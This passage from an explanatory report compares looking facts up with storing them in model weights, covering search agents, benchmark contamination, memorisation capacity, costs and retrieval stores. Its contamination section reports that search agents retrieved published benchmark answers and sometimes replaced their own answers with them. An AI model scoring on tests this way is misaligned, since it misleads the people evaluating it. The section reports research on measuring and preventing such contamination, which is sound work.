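Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them improved slightly. So search doesn't seem to make a capable model much more likely to answer impossible questions, but it doesn't help either. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its ability to abstain on unanswerable ones continued to decline.

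### Hard-to-find facts and a full context window

Every search also adds text to the context window. An agent that opens ten pages of 10,000 tokens each adds 100,000 tokens, most of which may be menus, scripts and unrelated articles. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), such irrelevant text makes answers worse. To reduce it, Anthropic has its Claude models write and run short programs that extract the relevant parts of the results before they reach the context window.

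Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers had people write questions with short answers that are easy to check, and confirmed that the systems of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve them. Systems therefore typically fail on BrowseComp because they can't find the right page, rather than because they misunderstand it.

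The second test, DeepSearchQA, asks for complete lists of answers. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the returned answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the agent returned:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If there are ten right answers and the agent returns eight answers, six of them right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. Stopping too early lowers the agent's recall, while padding the list lowers its precision.

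| Anthropic's own figures, February 2026 | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSearchQA (F1), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepSearchQA (F1), Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Across the two tests, filtering improved scores by an average of 11 percentage points and reduced input tokens by 24%. It didn't always save money, since Opus 4.6's token use went up when weighted by price. Anthropic notes that costs depend on how much code the model has to write. The figures come from a product announcement and show what two models could do in February 2026, not the best that any system can do.

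The comparison within each row is more informative than the scores themselves because the model and the questions are the same. Opus 4.6's 16-point gain must therefore come almost entirely from what entered its context window. A filter can also remove useful information. A program that keeps only paragraphs containing "Millbrook" would discard a table row that gives just the winner's name and her votes, so that row would never reach the model.

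BrowseComp scores from different research groups are hard to compare because the full test is expensive to run, and some groups use fewer questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a version with 120 questions, and *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a random sample of 200. Every BrowseComp question has an answer that someone has already found, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent notices that a fact isn't online, a task on which the models in Xie and colleagues' study did poorly.

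### When the agent finds the exam paper

Another weakness of a test with published answers is that an agent with web search may find them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Scale AI, examined this problem. Researchers often publish test questions and answers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, so an agent that searches for the wording of a question may land on the page with its answer.

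The team ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA. They logged every source and flagged a question if an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the test's name. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions on HLE, about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in the dataset and adopted it.

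The agents did better on the flagged HLE questions than on the rest, by more than 20 percentage points in one case. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by approximately 15%. That is good evidence that the leaked answers helped, but the effect on the overall score is small. For the agent with 84 flagged questions on HLE, losing 15 percentage points on those questions lowers the score on the whole test by only about half a point. That could still reorder two closely matched systems, but it can't explain why one of the agents scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without.

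Answers can also leak from sites other than Hugging Face. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each test's release. Later pages may include copies of the questions, but they may also contain legitimate new information, and the date filter can miss pages that carry no date. The 3% figure does not apply to every agent. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the dataset previews.

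The usual protections work badly here. Some test makers include a unique string of characters so that AI developers can recognise the test data and exclude it from training, but Han and colleagues found copies with the string removed. Others require users to request access, but anyone with access can upload the questions elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face by having a language model check whether the retrieved text contained the answer. They ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical tests. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it retrieved leaked answers for almost a quarter of the questions. The agent had a correct provisional answer in 19% of these cases at the turn when it retrieved the leak, and in 79% at the next turn. The first figure is on the low side because turns without a provisional answer counted as wrong.

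The researchers estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, based on 149 HLE questions on biology and chemistry. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared in the search results (20.8%). But those 77 may have been harder. The researchers found that the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by at most 2 points.

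How often answers leak is also a poor guide to how much the leaks help. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search, but it scored 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents on the same closed collection of pages, with the test material removed. That would make the scores fairer, but it would no longer test how an agent handles the live web. The testers must also decide what counts as a leak. One agent, Valyu, seems to search selected sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research. It found no leaked answers on the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed. Those PubMedQA results are contaminated if the test is meant to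 measure reasoning, but if it is meant to measure whether an agent can use PubMed as a memory, the agent should find the article that answers the question.

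## What a model's weights can hold and what a lookup costs

Searching takes time, costs money and sometimes returns the wrong page. If every useful fact fitted into a model's weights, a system would rarely need to search. Researchers measure the capacity of the weights in bits. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit to store, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Storing which of 300 equally likely universities a person attended therefore takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits.

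### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's details at random from fixed lists and turned them into English sentences. Because the details are random, a model can't work them out and has to memorise them. Each person adds:

16.04 (birth date) + 7.64 (birth city) + 8.23 (university) + 6.64 (field of study) + 8.04 (employer) + 1 (gender) ≈ 47.6 bits

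The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

A model can store part of a detail. If it gives the right university a probability of p, it has stored log₂(300 · p) bits about that detail. That is 8.2 bits if the model is certain, 7.2 if p is one half, and none if p is 1/300, a blind guess. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for all the people, included a similar term for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

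Measured capacity peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their shape, as long as each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, also found about 2 bits, both in ordinary models and in models that run the text through the same layers several times. Their result supports the estimate, but it doesn't validate the method because they used Allen-Zhu and Li's test.

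For a model with 3 billion parameters, the arithmetic is:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

6 billion ÷ 47.6 ≈ 126 million biographies

This is a maximum because it ignores the space the names take up. It also assumes the rule holds for a model six times as large as the largest in the experiment.

### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers calculated how many bits it takes to write down the whole collection with and without the model's predictions. The difference is the amount the model has memorised. As they enlarged the collection, this amount rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about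 36,000 strings. Across all their models, they estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

Morris and colleagues' estimate is 80% larger than 2 bits, though they call it "slightly larger". Neither team has isolated the reason, but the tasks differ. Random strings have no grammar to learn, so a model can use all its weights for memorising, and it only has to continue each string in the original order. With the biographies, the model must also learn English sentences, which don't count towards the total, and it must connect a name to six details regardless of their wording and order.

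The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues showed each model about 2 billion strings, counting repeats. In a collection of 36,000 strings, each would appear roughly 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure. The estimate of 2 bits is more relevant to a system that answers questions, because users ask for a detail linked to a name, not the rest of a string.

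### From 126 million biographies to 3 million

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They put these sources at 20.5 billion words and believe, though they haven't measured it, that they contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. But the estimate is for a model trained on a clean list of facts that each appear 1,000 times, and real models aren't trained that way.

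With only 100 appearances per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, and capacity for the useful facts fell by another factor of 20. If both losses applied to the model with 3 billion parameters, it would hold:

3 billion × 1 bit ÷ 20 = 150 million bits ≈ 3.2 million biographies

The useless text does much less damage if the useful text is labelled. When the researchers put the same marker before every biography, much as a web address might precede a page, the loss shrank from 20-fold to twofold. The models learned by themselves that text with this marker was worth memorising.

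A model may also store a fact in a form it can't use. According to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, if the training data contains only one biography of each person, in fixed wording, a model can learn to recite it and still answer almost no questions about the person. Many obscure facts appear on the web in just one wording, which sites copy from one another.

The web is also far too large for a model to memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of the size of the text. This comparison exaggerates the shortage because much of the text is repetitive, but the model still can't keep most of the details.

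### Rare facts

In the experiment with useless text, when the useful facts appeared 1,000 times instead of 100, the model stored about fifteen times as much information from them. A model trained on the web therefore tends to keep facts that many pages repeat and lose rarer ones.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same pattern in finished models by asking them about 345 computer scientists. To get full marks, a model had to give the person's research field and name a real paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, 140 models recognised 7% of the researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But citations and a related measure together explained only about 35% of the variation. Researchers known for a widely used piece of software did much better than their citations would predict, probably because manuals, tutorials and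 blog posts repeat their names.

Models can miss obscure facts even about famous subjects. For institutions, bridges and places with entries in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For subjects with five entries or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li infers that each fact has to appear often enough in its own right, since thousands of texts mention a well-known bridge but few give the year it opened. Li couldn't count the mentions in the training data to check this. If Li is right, a model could be trained on a thousand pages about Millbrook's weather and football club without retaining the name of its mayor.

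Models also gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about years, compared with less than 1% of those about capital cities. A model that hasn't stored a year can easily produce a plausible one, and the user can't tell it from a stored one.

### Estimating a closed model's size

Many AI companies don't publish the number of parameters in their models. Since larger models retain more obscure facts, Li used such facts to estimate it. The test has 1,400 questions, 1,311 of them after Li removed ambiguous ones, in seven levels of difficulty. Six reference models of increasing size determine the level of each question, and Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. On 93 models of known size, the score A rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters N:

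A = 0.159 · log₁₀ N + β

Here β is a constant. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points to A. For a closed model, Li measures A and solves for N.

The estimate for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that scored 82.6%, is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval is wide partly because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in size. If a model declines to answer 5% of the questions when it could have answered them correctly, it is estimated at half its actual size.

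This probably explains why the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models, and treats the estimates for cautious models as minimums. Estimates above 1 trillion also depend on very few open models of that size. In an earlier version of the paper, the scoring didn't match its description and the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Two outside readers pointed this out, and Li removed the penalty.

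Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. But scores on GPQA's science questions rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given size. Better training has evidently improved reasoning without fitting noticeably more obscure facts into each parameter.

### The case for lookup

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove this limit mathematically in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. They ask how many parameters a model needs to recall every fact in any collection of a given size.

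If the model has to answer from its weights, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. A counting argument shows why. If each of F facts can have any of V values, there are V^F possible collections, and the model needs different weights for each. With b usable bits in each of its P parameters, the weights can take at most 2^(bP) different settings. Therefore:

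2^(bP) ≥ V^F, so P ≥ F · log₂ V / b

With a billion facts, 300 possible values for each and 2 usable bits per parameter, P has to be at least 4.1 billion.

This limit doesn't apply to a model that can query a database. The model copies the name and the attribute from the question into a query, then copies the result into its answer. Copying works the same way for a thousand names as for a billion, so the researchers can construct a model whose size doesn't depend on the number of names.

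In a talk, Odonnat (2026) showed that, in practice, small models without a database had to grow in line with the number of facts to reach 95% recall. With a database, the required size stopped growing beyond a certain point. When there were few facts, even the models with a database memorised them. Only with more facts did they learn the general rule for writing a query, which also worked on databases they had never seen.

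The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It requires perfect recall, whereas a real model only needs the facts that people ask about. It also assumes that facts are independent of one another. Odonnat reports that related facts need fewer parameters, since a model can store what they have in common. Most importantly, the proof assumes a "proper retrieval tool" that returns the right value for every name and attribute. A purpose-built database can do that, but a web search for the mayor of Millbrook may return the wrong Millbrook. The theorem shows that a model's size need not limit how many facts it can look up, but it doesn't show that a search engine will find them or how much a larger store improves a real model's answers.

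### Changing, deleting and tracing a fact

Updating weights is less reliable than editing the text in a datastore. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's working weights without altering the file its developer distributes. In one reported test, the method stored 4,130 of 10,000 new facts in 3.3 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Given 1,000 new facts, it stored 612. Because the method must leave the file unchanged, these results are a poor guide to ordinary training, and the researchers attribute the missing facts to the training process rather than a lack of space. Still, an owner who adds 10,000 passages to a datastore can check that all of them are there.

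Deleting a fact from a model's weights is harder still, because they contain no separate entry for each fact. A developer can train the model to stop giving an answer, but will struggle to prove that no trace of the fact remains. The owner of a datastore can delete a passage containing the fact, although a model may still have the same fact in its weights. On the live web, developers and users can delete only what is on their own pages.

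A model can answer from its weights without a connection or a search, but the reader then has no source to check. A datastore can also work offline if the machine has room for it, and a compressed index such as CompactDS's keeps the delay short. With live search, the model has to wait for the search engine and then for each page, and every further query in an agent's loop adds to the delay.

### The price of a fact

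Whether a lookup is worth its price depends mostly on how often people need the fact. This example assumes round prices, not any company's current rates: 1 cent per search call and $3 per million tokens the model reads. If each search brings in 10,000 tokens of web pages, the reading costs 3 cents and the whole lookup 4 cents.

Suppose also that getting one fact into the weights costs $1,000, including tests to check that the model's other answers haven't got worse. A third option is to search once, save a passage of 340 tokens, and give it to the model whenever the question comes up. Reading the passage costs about a tenth of a cent.

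| | Fact needed once | Fact needed a million times |
|---|---|---|
| Live search every time | $0.04 | $40,000 |
| One search, then a saved passage | $0.04 | about $1,020 |
| Training the fact into the weights | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Training breaks even with live search after 1,000 ÷ 0.04 = 25,000 uses, and with the saved passage after almost a million. Most of the saving on a popular fact therefore comes from not repeating the search, and a developer can get that by saving the passage instead of changing the weights.

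Training costs less per fact when it adds many facts at once. If the same $1,000 put 4,130 facts into the weights, each would cost 24 cents, as much as six live searches. But the developer would have to pay for all of them in advance, including those that nobody ever asks about. Some facts also change, so training on a fact saves money only if people ask about it often enough before it changes. If Millbrook elects a new mayor after 10,000 people have asked for the old one's name, live search would have cost $400, less than the $1,000 spent on training that one name.

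## How much a larger store improves a model

A developer who has a model look facts up still has to decide how much text to store. A larger store contains more answers, but it also contains more passages that only resemble an answer, and it takes more computation to embed and search.

### RETRO's trillion-token store

Most retrieval systems before 2021 searched Wikipedia, which has roughly 4 billion tokens. RETRO searched up to 1.75 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, encyclopedia articles and computer code. It splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from the store, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document, and uses them to predict the next chunk. If the input resembles an old news report, the rest of that report probably contains some of the words that come next.

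One comparison in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* uses perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. RETRO's developers gave one model several different stores and had it predict a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Store | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity |
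|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.97 |
| 1% of the full collection | 18 | 20.33 |
| 10% of the full collection | 179 | 14.95 |
| Full collection | 1,792 | 3.92 |
| C4, a filtered web crawl | 174 | 10.23 |

Each addition of text from the same collection helped, but the choice of collection also mattered. Wikipedia did better than a mixed sample more than four times as large, and C4 did better than a mixed sample of the same size.

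RETRO's developers attribute the 3.92 partly to near-copies of the test articles that they had failed to remove from the store. They therefore also tested RETRO on Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited in September 2021, after the team had collected its text. RETRO still predicted these better than models without retrieval, at every model size. When Shao and colleagues later removed from their own store every passage that shared eight consecutive words with the target text, most of the improvement in perplexity disappeared, but some remained.

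The store improved prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. On most parts of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, RETRO with 7.5 billion parameters beat two models without retrieval that had 178 billion and 280 billion. Retrieval did not help on mathematics problems or logs of technical chat.

RETRO also correctly answered 45.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, while a model of similar size without retrieval answered 30.4%. But for this test, a different system selected the 20 Wikipedia passages that RETRO received with each question. The much smaller RAG model had already reached 44.5% in 2020, also using Wikipedia. The result therefore doesn't show whether a store of a trillion tokens helps a model answer questions.

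### MassiveDS and question answering

In 2024, Shao and colleagues tested how much a larger store improves a model, using MassiveDS, a store of 1.44 trillion tokens. Of these, 1.19 trillion come from general web pages. The rest come from scientific papers (98 billion), code (53 billion), encyclopedia articles (32 billion), books (26 billion), question-and-answer forums (20 billion), mathematics (14 billion) and biomedical articles (6.5 billion). For each question, the model received the three best passages.

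Building a separate index for every store size would have taken too many resources, so the researchers retrieved the 1,000 best passages from the full store and kept each with a fixed probability, such as 10%. At 10%, the top three passages kept are almost certainly the same three that a search of a random tenth of the store would have returned. This let the researchers simulate stores as small as 1% of the full size with a single index.

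On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on Natural Questions, accuracy rose with every increase in store size. With a store of less than 100 billion tokens, Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, beat both the 13-billion-parameter version and the newer Llama-3 8B when those two had no store. Pythia-1B, an older model with 1 billion parameters, needed about 100 billion tokens to match the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

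The results were different on harder exams. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, every Llama model improved as the store grew, but the smaller model with a store didn't overtake the larger one without one. On MedQA's medical questions, only Llama-2 7B gained much. Shao and colleagues suspect that these questions require more reasoning and that their store lacks the right textbooks.

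The model's ability also mattered. The Pythia models scored close to chance on MMLU with or without the store, even at 12 billion parameters. The OLMo models, which had trained on more and better text, consistently scored higher with the store. But on the two sets of factual questions, the two families did about equally well for the same amount of computation. The researchers infer that a model learns to pick a fact out of a passage early in training, but that using a passage to solve a problem takes a better model.

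### What embedding costs, and what searching adds

The case for a large store rests partly on its price. Processing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations in a model with N parameters, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Shao and colleagues' embedding model has 177 million parameters, so for each token:

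Training a 7B model: 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations

Embedding: 2 × 177 million = 354 million operations

Embedding a token therefore takes about 1/120 as much computation as training the 7B model on it. The computation used to embed all of MassiveDS would train the 7B model on only about 12 billion tokens.

This leaves out the computation needed for every later search, which Shao and colleagues mention but don't analyse. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the three passages add 1,020. The 7B model then needs 2 × 7 billion × 1,120 ≈ 15.7 trillion operations to read its input. The 13B model without a store needs 2 × 13 billion × 100 = 2.6 trillion, a sixth as many. Comparing the question with all 4.2 billion passage vectors adds 6.5 trillion, although a compressed index would avoid most of that.

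The smaller model still saves computation in training. If both models trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 7B model would use about 72 sextillion (7.2 × 10²²) fewer operations. Embedding the store would use some of that saving, and the rest would equal the extra computation for about 3.6 billion short questions. A popular assistant might receive that many questions, which is more than a research group will ever ask.

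The factor of 120 also depends on the embedding model being small. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, the embedding model has 8 billion parameters and the largest language model has 3 billion. Embedding a token then takes 16 billion operations and training the largest model on it takes 18 billion, so the advantage almost disappears. For the smallest language model, with 30 million parameters, embedding the largest store took nearly 12 times as much computation as training the model. A million searches, with five passages read for each, took 2.2% as much computation as training the largest model. At that rate, searching would use more computation than training after about 45 million questions.

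### Train on the text or store it

MassiveDS was added to the text the models had already trained on. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* instead examines how a developer with a fixed amount of text should divide it between training and a retrieval store.

The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They built stores of up to 20 billion tokens from a part of the same collection that the models had not trained on. Each smaller store was a subset of the larger ones, so that only the size changed. They then looked for a formula that predicts a model's error L from its size, its training text and its store:

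L = A · n^(−α) + B · d^(−β) − C · n^(−δ) · s^(−ζ) · ln(1 + η · r) + L₀

- L is the perplexity of the right answer, so lower is better.
- A · n^(−α) is the part of the error that shrinks as the model grows. Here n is its number of parameters in billions.
- B · d^(−β) is the part that shrinks with more training text, where d is the number of training tokens in billions.
- C · n^(−δ) · s^(−ζ) · ln(1 + η · r) is the improvement from a store of r billion tokens. The logarithm makes each further token worth less than the one before, and η sets how soon this happens. With s for the number of training tokens per parameter, a positive δ means that small models gain more, and a positive ζ that lightly trained models do.
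- L₀ is the error that remains however large everything else becomes.

The other constants differ from test to test. In a simpler fit without δ and ζ, η for Natural Questions was 10, the highest value the researchers allowed. With that value, the first billion tokens in the store give ln(11) / ln(201) ≈ 45% of the improvement that 20 billion give.

On held-out data, the formula's predictions were off by 6.3% on average. Without a term for the store, the error was 9.2%, so model size and training text explain most of the differences between models. A formula in which the store's benefit approaches a ceiling fitted just as well as the logarithmic one, which has no ceiling, so we evidently can't tell from stores of up to 20 billion tokens whether the gains would continue at a trillion.

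For a practical choice, the researchers calculated how many training tokens one stored token replaces. On Natural Questions, the figure was 0.23 for models with about one training token per parameter, 2.72 at ten and 13.63 at a hundred. Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens of spare text:

| Training so far | After training on the spare text | After storing it instead |
|---|---|---|
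| 1 billion tokens | 3 billion | as good as 1.5 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 12 billion | as good as 15.4 billion |
| 100 billion tokens | 102 billion | as good as 127 billion |

The first model should train on the text and the other two should store it. This assumes that the ratios also hold for 2 billion tokens, although the researchers measured them at the best store size they found for each model. Over all tests and model sizes, storing text became a better use of it than training once a model had trained on about four tokens per parameter. For a 7B model that is 29 billion tokens, and the OLMo model of that size in Shao and colleagues' experiments had trained on 2 trillion.

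The improvement can be small even when the ratio is high. For Natural Questions, β is 0.35, so increasing the training text from 100 billion to 127 billion tokens reduces the training-text part of the error by only 8%. Storing text looks efficient here largely because further training helps so little. The most extreme case is CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where one stored token replaced as many as 1,951 training tokens. Its β is only 0.087, so the model would need more than three times as much training text to reduce that part of the error by a tenth.

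A developer can also train a model on the same text it puts in the store, as RETRO's developers did. The model's weights retain only a small part of the training text, so the store can still supply missing details.

### Whether small or large models gain more

Retrieval improved perplexity most for small and lightly trained models, and the benefit had almost vanished at 3 billion parameters. But when the researchers refitted the formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more. ζ ranged from −0.47 to −0.92, so a model with ten times as much training text gains three to eight times as much accuracy from the same store.

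Both results can be true because perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives wrong answers. Suppose the answer is one token long, and a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 4%. A retrieved passage on the right topic raises these to 5% and 8%. Perplexity falls from 100 to 20, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. In a larger model, the passage might raise the right answer from 30% to 40% and lower the wrong one from 35% to 30%. Perplexity falls only from 3.3 to 2.5, but the model now answers correctly.

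For someone who wants correct answers, accuracy is the better guide. The accuracy results also match Shao and colleagues' finding that the stronger OLMo models benefited on MMLU while the Pythia models did not. However, they cover only multiple-choice tests. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where a model must write its own answer, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed between configurations, so the researchers could not fit the formula.

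Asked when anyone was last on the moon, one model answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 with retrieved passages about the Apollo programme. Other searches were less useful. For school mathematics, they mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Even for factual questions, the passages were often on the right topic but lacked the name or date needed. Judging from the passages examined, which were only some of those retrieved, a better retriever would probably have increased the gains.

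### Breadth and selection

SPHERE, an earlier store of 90 billion tokens from the web, did not always do better than Wikipedia, according to Shao and colleagues. In their own experiments, MassiveDS equalled or beat Wikipedia on all four sets of questions. The table gives the scores of Llama-2 7B:

| | No store | Wikipedia (2018) | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
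| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% |

Wikipedia alone supplied at least about two thirds of the improvement on every set. Getting the rest took roughly 500 times as much text. Natural Questions favours Wikipedia because its makers took the answers from a 2018 copy, but that explanation doesn't apply to the other three sets. On MedQA, the model scored 39.8% with a store of only books, slightly more than with MassiveDS.

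In 2025, Lyu and colleagues looked for a middle way with CompactDS, which combines a severely filtered web crawl with smaller specialised sources. They tested each source separately, using Llama 3.1 8B, the same fast search and three passages per question:

| Store | MMLU-Pro | Competition mathematics | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | 44.1% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
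| Educational text | 47.4% | 45.9% | 51.3% |
| Filtered web pages | 45.1% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Wikipedia (2023) | 43.0% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Program code | 40.4% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| All sources | 47.7% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

The filtered web pages make up nearly half of CompactDS, but educational text and the much smaller mathematics collection each gave better results on average. When the model could search only web pages or only program code, it solved fewer mathematics problems than with no store.

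The full mixture had the best average, and removing even the weakest sources lowered performance. But on competition mathematics it scored below the mathematics collection alone, probably because passages from other sources took some of the three places for retrieved passages. With ten places, the mixture reached 53.3%. A tool for one subject may therefore do better with a specialised store, while a general assistant needs the mixture because its questions can be on any subject.

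Filtering has helped in some experiments and made little difference in others. Shao and colleagues tried removing very short documents, documents whose language was uncertain and documents full of punctuation. This changed little, probably because the suppliers of their text had already applied similar filters. Removing duplicates mattered more. Without it, accuracy on Natural Questions tended to level off as the store grew, since a larger store holds more copies of the same passage. Lyu and colleagues used a much stricter filter, which selects text for educational value, and they report that filters designed for training text generally improve a store as well.

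All of these scores come from trivia and exam questions, which are easier to answer from a store that contains reference works. The unfiltered web could be a better store for a question about a local election, even if it scored lower on every test in the table.

### From small models to frontier systems

Lyu and colleagues found that CompactDS improved the scores of even a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest in these experiments, which counts against the idea that retrieval only compensates for a small model. The scaling formula is based on much smaller models, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters. That model had at most 25 training tokens per parameter, while the 7B OLMo model had nearly 300. Fitted to the five smaller sizes, the formula predicted the 3B model's results to within 5.3% on average. That is encouraging for a step from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, but a frontier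 model may be hundreds of times larger than the 3B model.

The exact break-even points therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. Llama-2 7B could overtake a 13B model on trivia because the larger model's weights also lacked many of the answers. A frontier model's weights contain far more of them, and a store can add little where the model is already right, as Gemini Deep Research was on nearly all of its MedQA questions.

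The finding that better models make better use of what they read is more likely to carry over, because the OLMo results and the accuracy fits both support it. Larger models still lack knowledge of recent events and many obscure facts, so search can help them a great deal, as it helped one agent on Humanity's Last Exam. None of these experiments varied the size of a frontier model's store, so they don't show how much such a model would gain from ten times as much text.

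## Whether a small model could leave its facts to the web

If a model can look facts up, its developer could try to leave most of them out of the weights and keep only the ability to reason. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls such a model a "cognitive core". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described it as an "intelligent entity that is stripped from knowledge". He would like models to "have less memory so that they have to look things up". He thinks a billion parameters might be enough, about a thousandth of the size he gives for today's leading models.

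In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive described a similar ideal the same year, "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". According to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), he told a conference that a model used to store facts is "a very slow, expensive, very broken database". He added that OpenAI was not about to release anything like his ideal.

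Karpathy's model would search for what it needs, while Altman's would always have its user's emails, books and conversations in its context window and would also have tools for reaching other sources. A trillion tokens is nearly the size of MassiveDS. Reading that many tokens once would cost $3 million at the price assumed earlier, $3 per million tokens.

Karpathy gives two reasons why less memory might help. He told Patel that models rely too much on what they remember, so they do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet, whereas people remember poorly and have to look for general patterns. He also believes that models have to be so large mainly because most of their training text is junk, which also takes up parameters.

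Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, gives a more practical reason. A model that sorts someone's email shouldn't have to calculate with the weights that store the order of the kings of England. By his rough estimate, a phone would take about 30 seconds to produce each token of a large model's answer, while it could run a small enough model all day for almost nothing.

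The proposal depends on four assumptions:

- Most of a large model's parameters store facts.
- A model can do without those facts and still reason well.
- The model will notice when it lacks a fact.
- The store will reliably supply the fact.

### What the extra parameters do

Li divides a model's parameters N into three parts:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

N_fact is the number of parameters that store facts, N_proc the number that support skills such as reasoning, and N_ling the number that support grammar and vocabulary. Li argues that better training can shrink N_proc and N_ling but not N_fact. The equation alone doesn't show that N_fact is the largest part.

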